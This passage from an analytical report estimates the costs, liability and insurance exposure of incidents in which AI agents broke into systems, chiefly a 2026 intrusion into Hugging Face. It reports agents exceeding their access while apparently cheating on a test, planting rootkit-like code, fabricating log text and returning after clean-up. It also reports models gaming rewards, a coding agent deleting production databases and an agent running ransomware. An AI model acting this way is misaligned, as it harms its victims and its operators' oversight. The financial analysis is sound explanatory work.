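Some of these costs grow with each day an intruder is inside, while others hardly change. With a middle value for each job, the estimate for the two and a half days inside Hugging Face is \$1.22 million. To show how the total changes with time, we assume that investigation costs \$500,000 to set up, plus \$80,000 for each day of activity to be reconstructed. We also assume that the cost of rebuilding doubles by the tenth day, when the agents have reached everything, and then stops growing.

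| Job | 1 day | 2.5 days | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation, including outside help and computing | \$580,000 | \$700,000 | \$1,300,000 | \$2,900,000 |
| Replacing credentials | \$70,000 | \$70,000 | \$70,000 | \$70,000 |
| Rebuilding | \$300,000 | \$300,000 | \$600,000 | \$600,000 |
| Lawyers and notification | \$150,000 | \$150,000 | \$150,000 | \$150,000 |
| Total | \$1,100,000 | \$1,220,000 | \$2,120,000 | \$3,720,000 |

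An intrusion that lasts twelve times as long costs about three times as much. Locking the agents out a day and a half sooner would have cut the cost by only 10 per cent, because they had administrative access within about a day and Hugging Face would still have had to replace its keys and rebuild. A company would have to stop fast intruders within hours to avoid most of the cost.

IBM's average of \$1,100 an hour would give \$66,000 for 60 hours, less than the cost of outside forensics in the low case. Legal and notification costs jump when an intruder opens a new customer's database, no matter which day that happens. If the company had to take its service offline, lost business would grow with every hour of downtime.

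### What OpenAI spent

All three estimates cover only the victim's costs. According to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had used 3 million GPU hours to investigate the incident by early August, and its models had searched more than 7 billion logs. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that this much computing was worth \$4 million to \$15 million, depending on the chips, and she considers \$7 million a safe estimate.

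That is almost six times the middle estimate for Hugging Face, and it excludes the cost of OpenAI's staff and lawyers, CrowdStrike's fees and the rebuilding of OpenAI's cluster. Adding only the computing cost to the bottom-up range gives a combined cost of \$4.3 million to \$20.2 million. A model that counts only the victim's costs could therefore leave out most of the cost of an incident like this.

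Forlini cautions that OpenAI may have moved the computing from its research budget instead of buying more. In that case the cost is the research it gave up, which may be worth more or less than the price of the chips.

### Pauses and reassigned staff

OpenAI also delayed some of its own training. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on August 28. It also says the work caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount.

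After the incidents that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported, Anthropic stopped outside firms' cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had resumed most of this training by the end of August, though some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

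The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions this alongside the pauses that followed the incidents. But the move started in April, as Fortune (2026) also reports, before Anthropic found its first three break-ins in July. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

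At \$1,500 a day, 150 engineers cost \$11.25 million over ten working weeks. None of this should be counted in the cost of incidents that Anthropic had not yet discovered. Anthropic would have paid these engineers anyway, so a better measure is the value of the features they would have built instead.

### Pricing a pause

One way to put a price on a training pause is to value the computing power that stands idle:

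$$\text{cost charged to the incident} = N \times h \times p \times u \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips assigned to the paused training, $h$ is the length of the pause in hours, $p$ is the hourly price of a chip, $u$ is the share of the computing that stays idle, and $a$ is the share of the pause that the incident caused.

Forlini's \$7 million for 3 million GPU hours works out to about \$2.33 per GPU hour. Suppose OpenAI had assigned 50,000 chips to the training. Over two weeks, or 336 hours, they would provide 16.8 million GPU hours, worth \$39.2 million. If the company found other work for three-quarters of the chips, the idle computing would be worth \$9.8 million. If the incident accounted for half of the pause, its share of that cost would be \$4.9 million. The number of chips, the three-quarters and the half are invented.

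Some of the chips probably stayed in use, because OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and safety tests. OpenAI also says it is strengthening its safeguards both because of the breach and because of the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. If OpenAI would have needed this time before releasing Astra anyway, the breach affected when the pause happened more than how much it cost.

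Pauses can also be routine. In February 2026, months before anyone knew of these incidents, Anthropic discarded three days of training because a model had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. The safeguards built during a pause may prevent later incidents, so attributing their full cost to one breach would overstate the cost of that breach.

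Idle computing is only part of the cost. A developer whose product comes out two weeks late may also lose customers to a rival, and the formula doesn't include that loss.

### Agents that don't sell what they steal

Survey averages come mostly from breaches in which someone might misuse the data. The agents in the July incident were trying to cheat on a test, so Hugging Face's customers face less risk of fraud. The company probably needs to spend less than average on credit monitoring and compensation, but it still had to replace its keys.

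An attack isn't always cheaper for the victim when the attacker has no interest in money. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, describe a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig believes an AI agent carried out without a person directing it. The agent encrypted a production database, displayed the key once and discarded it. Criminals who want a ransom usually have a reason to keep the data recoverable, but this victim couldn't have recovered the data by paying. Whoever launched the agent may well have intended the attack, which would make it misuse rather than loss of control, but an agent outside its operator's control could also leave data unrecoverable.

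### One model and many victims

Cost models for single breaches treat firms' losses as independent, and insurers rely on that assumption when they set aside money for claims. If an AI model has the same fault wherever it runs, or many of its agents find the same weakness in widely used software, many firms suffer losses at the same time.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing \$1 million in a year. The expected total is \$100 million however the losses are related. The spread around it is

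$$\text{standard deviation} = L\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

where $L$ is the loss per firm, $n$ is the number of firms, $p$ is each firm's chance of a loss, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two firms' losses. With no correlation, the standard deviation is about \$10 million, so the insurer can plan for a total close to \$100 million. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to \$100 million. If all the firms fail together or not at all, there is a 1 per cent chance of a \$10 billion bill.

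Nobody has measured this correlation for AI incidents. One developer's agents can affect many organisations within a few months, as OpenAI's warnings to more than 100 of them show, but most of those warned may have lost nothing. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry could absorb one \$400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

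### Doubtful evidence and repeat visits

A bottom-up sum requires the number of machines to rebuild, which depends on what investigators can rule out. The agents had scattered test code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence) across Hugging Face's systems. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* also mentions thousands of lines of log text that the agents had made up. A post from SANS, which trains security staff, recommends rebuilding from clean copies rather than trying to reconstruct an attack path that may be partly fictional.

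Rebuilding every suspect machine can be cheaper even when most of them are clean. If rebuilding a server costs \$2,000 and leaving a compromised one in place would cost \$500,000, rebuilding is worthwhile whenever the chance of compromise is above 0.4 per cent. If all the suspect machines are rebuilt, an estimate based only on those with proven damage would be far too low.

The estimates also assume that an incident ends once. If the same system has a chance $q$ of coming back after each clean-up, at the same cost $C$ each time, the expected total is

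$$C(1 + q + q^2 + \dots) = \frac{C}{1-q}$$

A 20 per cent chance that the agents return raises the middle estimate from \$1.22 million to about \$1.53 million. A second clean-up could be cheaper because staff know what to look for, or someone else could have to pay for it. For example, the agents that returned on July 19, using material from the earlier runs, damaged OpenAI's own systems.

### Who is liable

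Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and provide \$100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences. Because the computing was meant for defences, the \$100 million is not an estimate of the damage. It is at least 19 times the bottom-up total. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earns a 70 per cent margin on computing, in which case providing \$100 million worth at its selling prices would cost the company about \$30 million. The Next Web reported in late July that Delangue had not sued and that OpenAI had not agreed to either request.

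Help Net Security writes that the companies "settled their dispute" when Hugging Face joined OpenAI's Trusted Access program, which gives approved security teams less restricted models. The article mentions no payment, so the settlement provides no figure for the loss. It also leaves open who would pay for a future incident.

A victim that did sue would probably have to show that the operator was careless. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Stewarts, says that proving an agent has "gone rogue" is unlikely to be enough unless the operator also failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the breach. In this case, Hugging Face could point to the decision to continue testing after the June 27 alert. OpenAI could answer that its agents used previously unknown flaws.

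Other firms, such as the maker of the package server, might share liability, but the law on faulty software is no clearer. Surnow notes that SolarWinds escaped liability for a 2020 attack that spread through its product, and says the US government should decide when AI providers are liable for what their models do. Customers and public bodies also often sue the breached company for losing their data.

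### What insurance would pay

A cyber policy would probably cover much of a loss like Hugging Face's. Typical wording covers unauthorised access regardless of who or what gained it, and Stewarts finds that insurers have not widely added AI exclusions to cyber policies.

Insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). Some now state that they cover security failures caused by AI but cap the payment. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a \$5 million policy that pays at most \$500,000 for an AI claim. That would cover the low case of \$310,000 but less than 10 per cent of the high case.

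The insurance payment may still be less than the loss. Some insurers now state that they cover security failures caused by AI but cap the amount they pay. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a \$5 million policy that pays at most \$500,000 for an AI claim. That would cover the low case of \$310,000 but leave more than 90 per cent of the high case uninsured.

The payment also depends on how the insurer counts events. Suppose a policy has a \$250,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. If the insurer treats the incident as one event, it pays \$970,000 of the middle estimate of \$1.22 million. If it treats the agents' actions as four separate attacks of equal cost, it subtracts the deductible four times and pays \$220,000. When a loss is far above the policy's limit, the policyholder may prefer that it count as several events, because each could have its own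 limit.

Insurance cover is less certain when a firm's own agent does the damage. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent had a valid access token and there was no intruder, so a policy that pays only for unauthorised access might pay nothing.

Operators have the weakest insurance position. Stewarts explains that an operator's cyber policy doesn't automatically cover its liability for an attack on someone else, and that professional liability insurance generally requires a wrongful act. Many policies also exclude intentional harm, though the firm argues that an agent's apparently deliberate break-in should not count as the company's intention. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Investor Funds to Settle Copyright Suits* (2025) reports that OpenAI had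 secured up to \$300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, but does not say whether this includes break-ins.

AI exclusions have spread fastest in general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to third parties. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year. Artzt and deVadoss write that most large insurers have adopted this wording or something broader. But Erin Kenneally, whom Hinton interviewed, warns that an insurer may file an exclusion without applying it, so the number of records doesn't show how many firms have lost cover.

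Insurers also lack a good way to set the price. They often judge a firm by standard security controls, such as login checks and software updates. Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, reviewed 357 public AI incidents and found that no standard control would have helped in 329 of them. Many of the incidents were harmful outputs rather than break-ins, so the share could be much lower for cyber incidents alone.

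Some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure harms many customers at once, which leaves the victims to bear those losses. Artzt and deVadoss see a precedent in nuclear power. In the 1950s, no insurer would accept unlimited liability for a reactor accident. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability and had the government cover part of the losses beyond private insurance. A similar law for AI would make it clearer who pays, but taxpayers would bear part of the risk that developers create.
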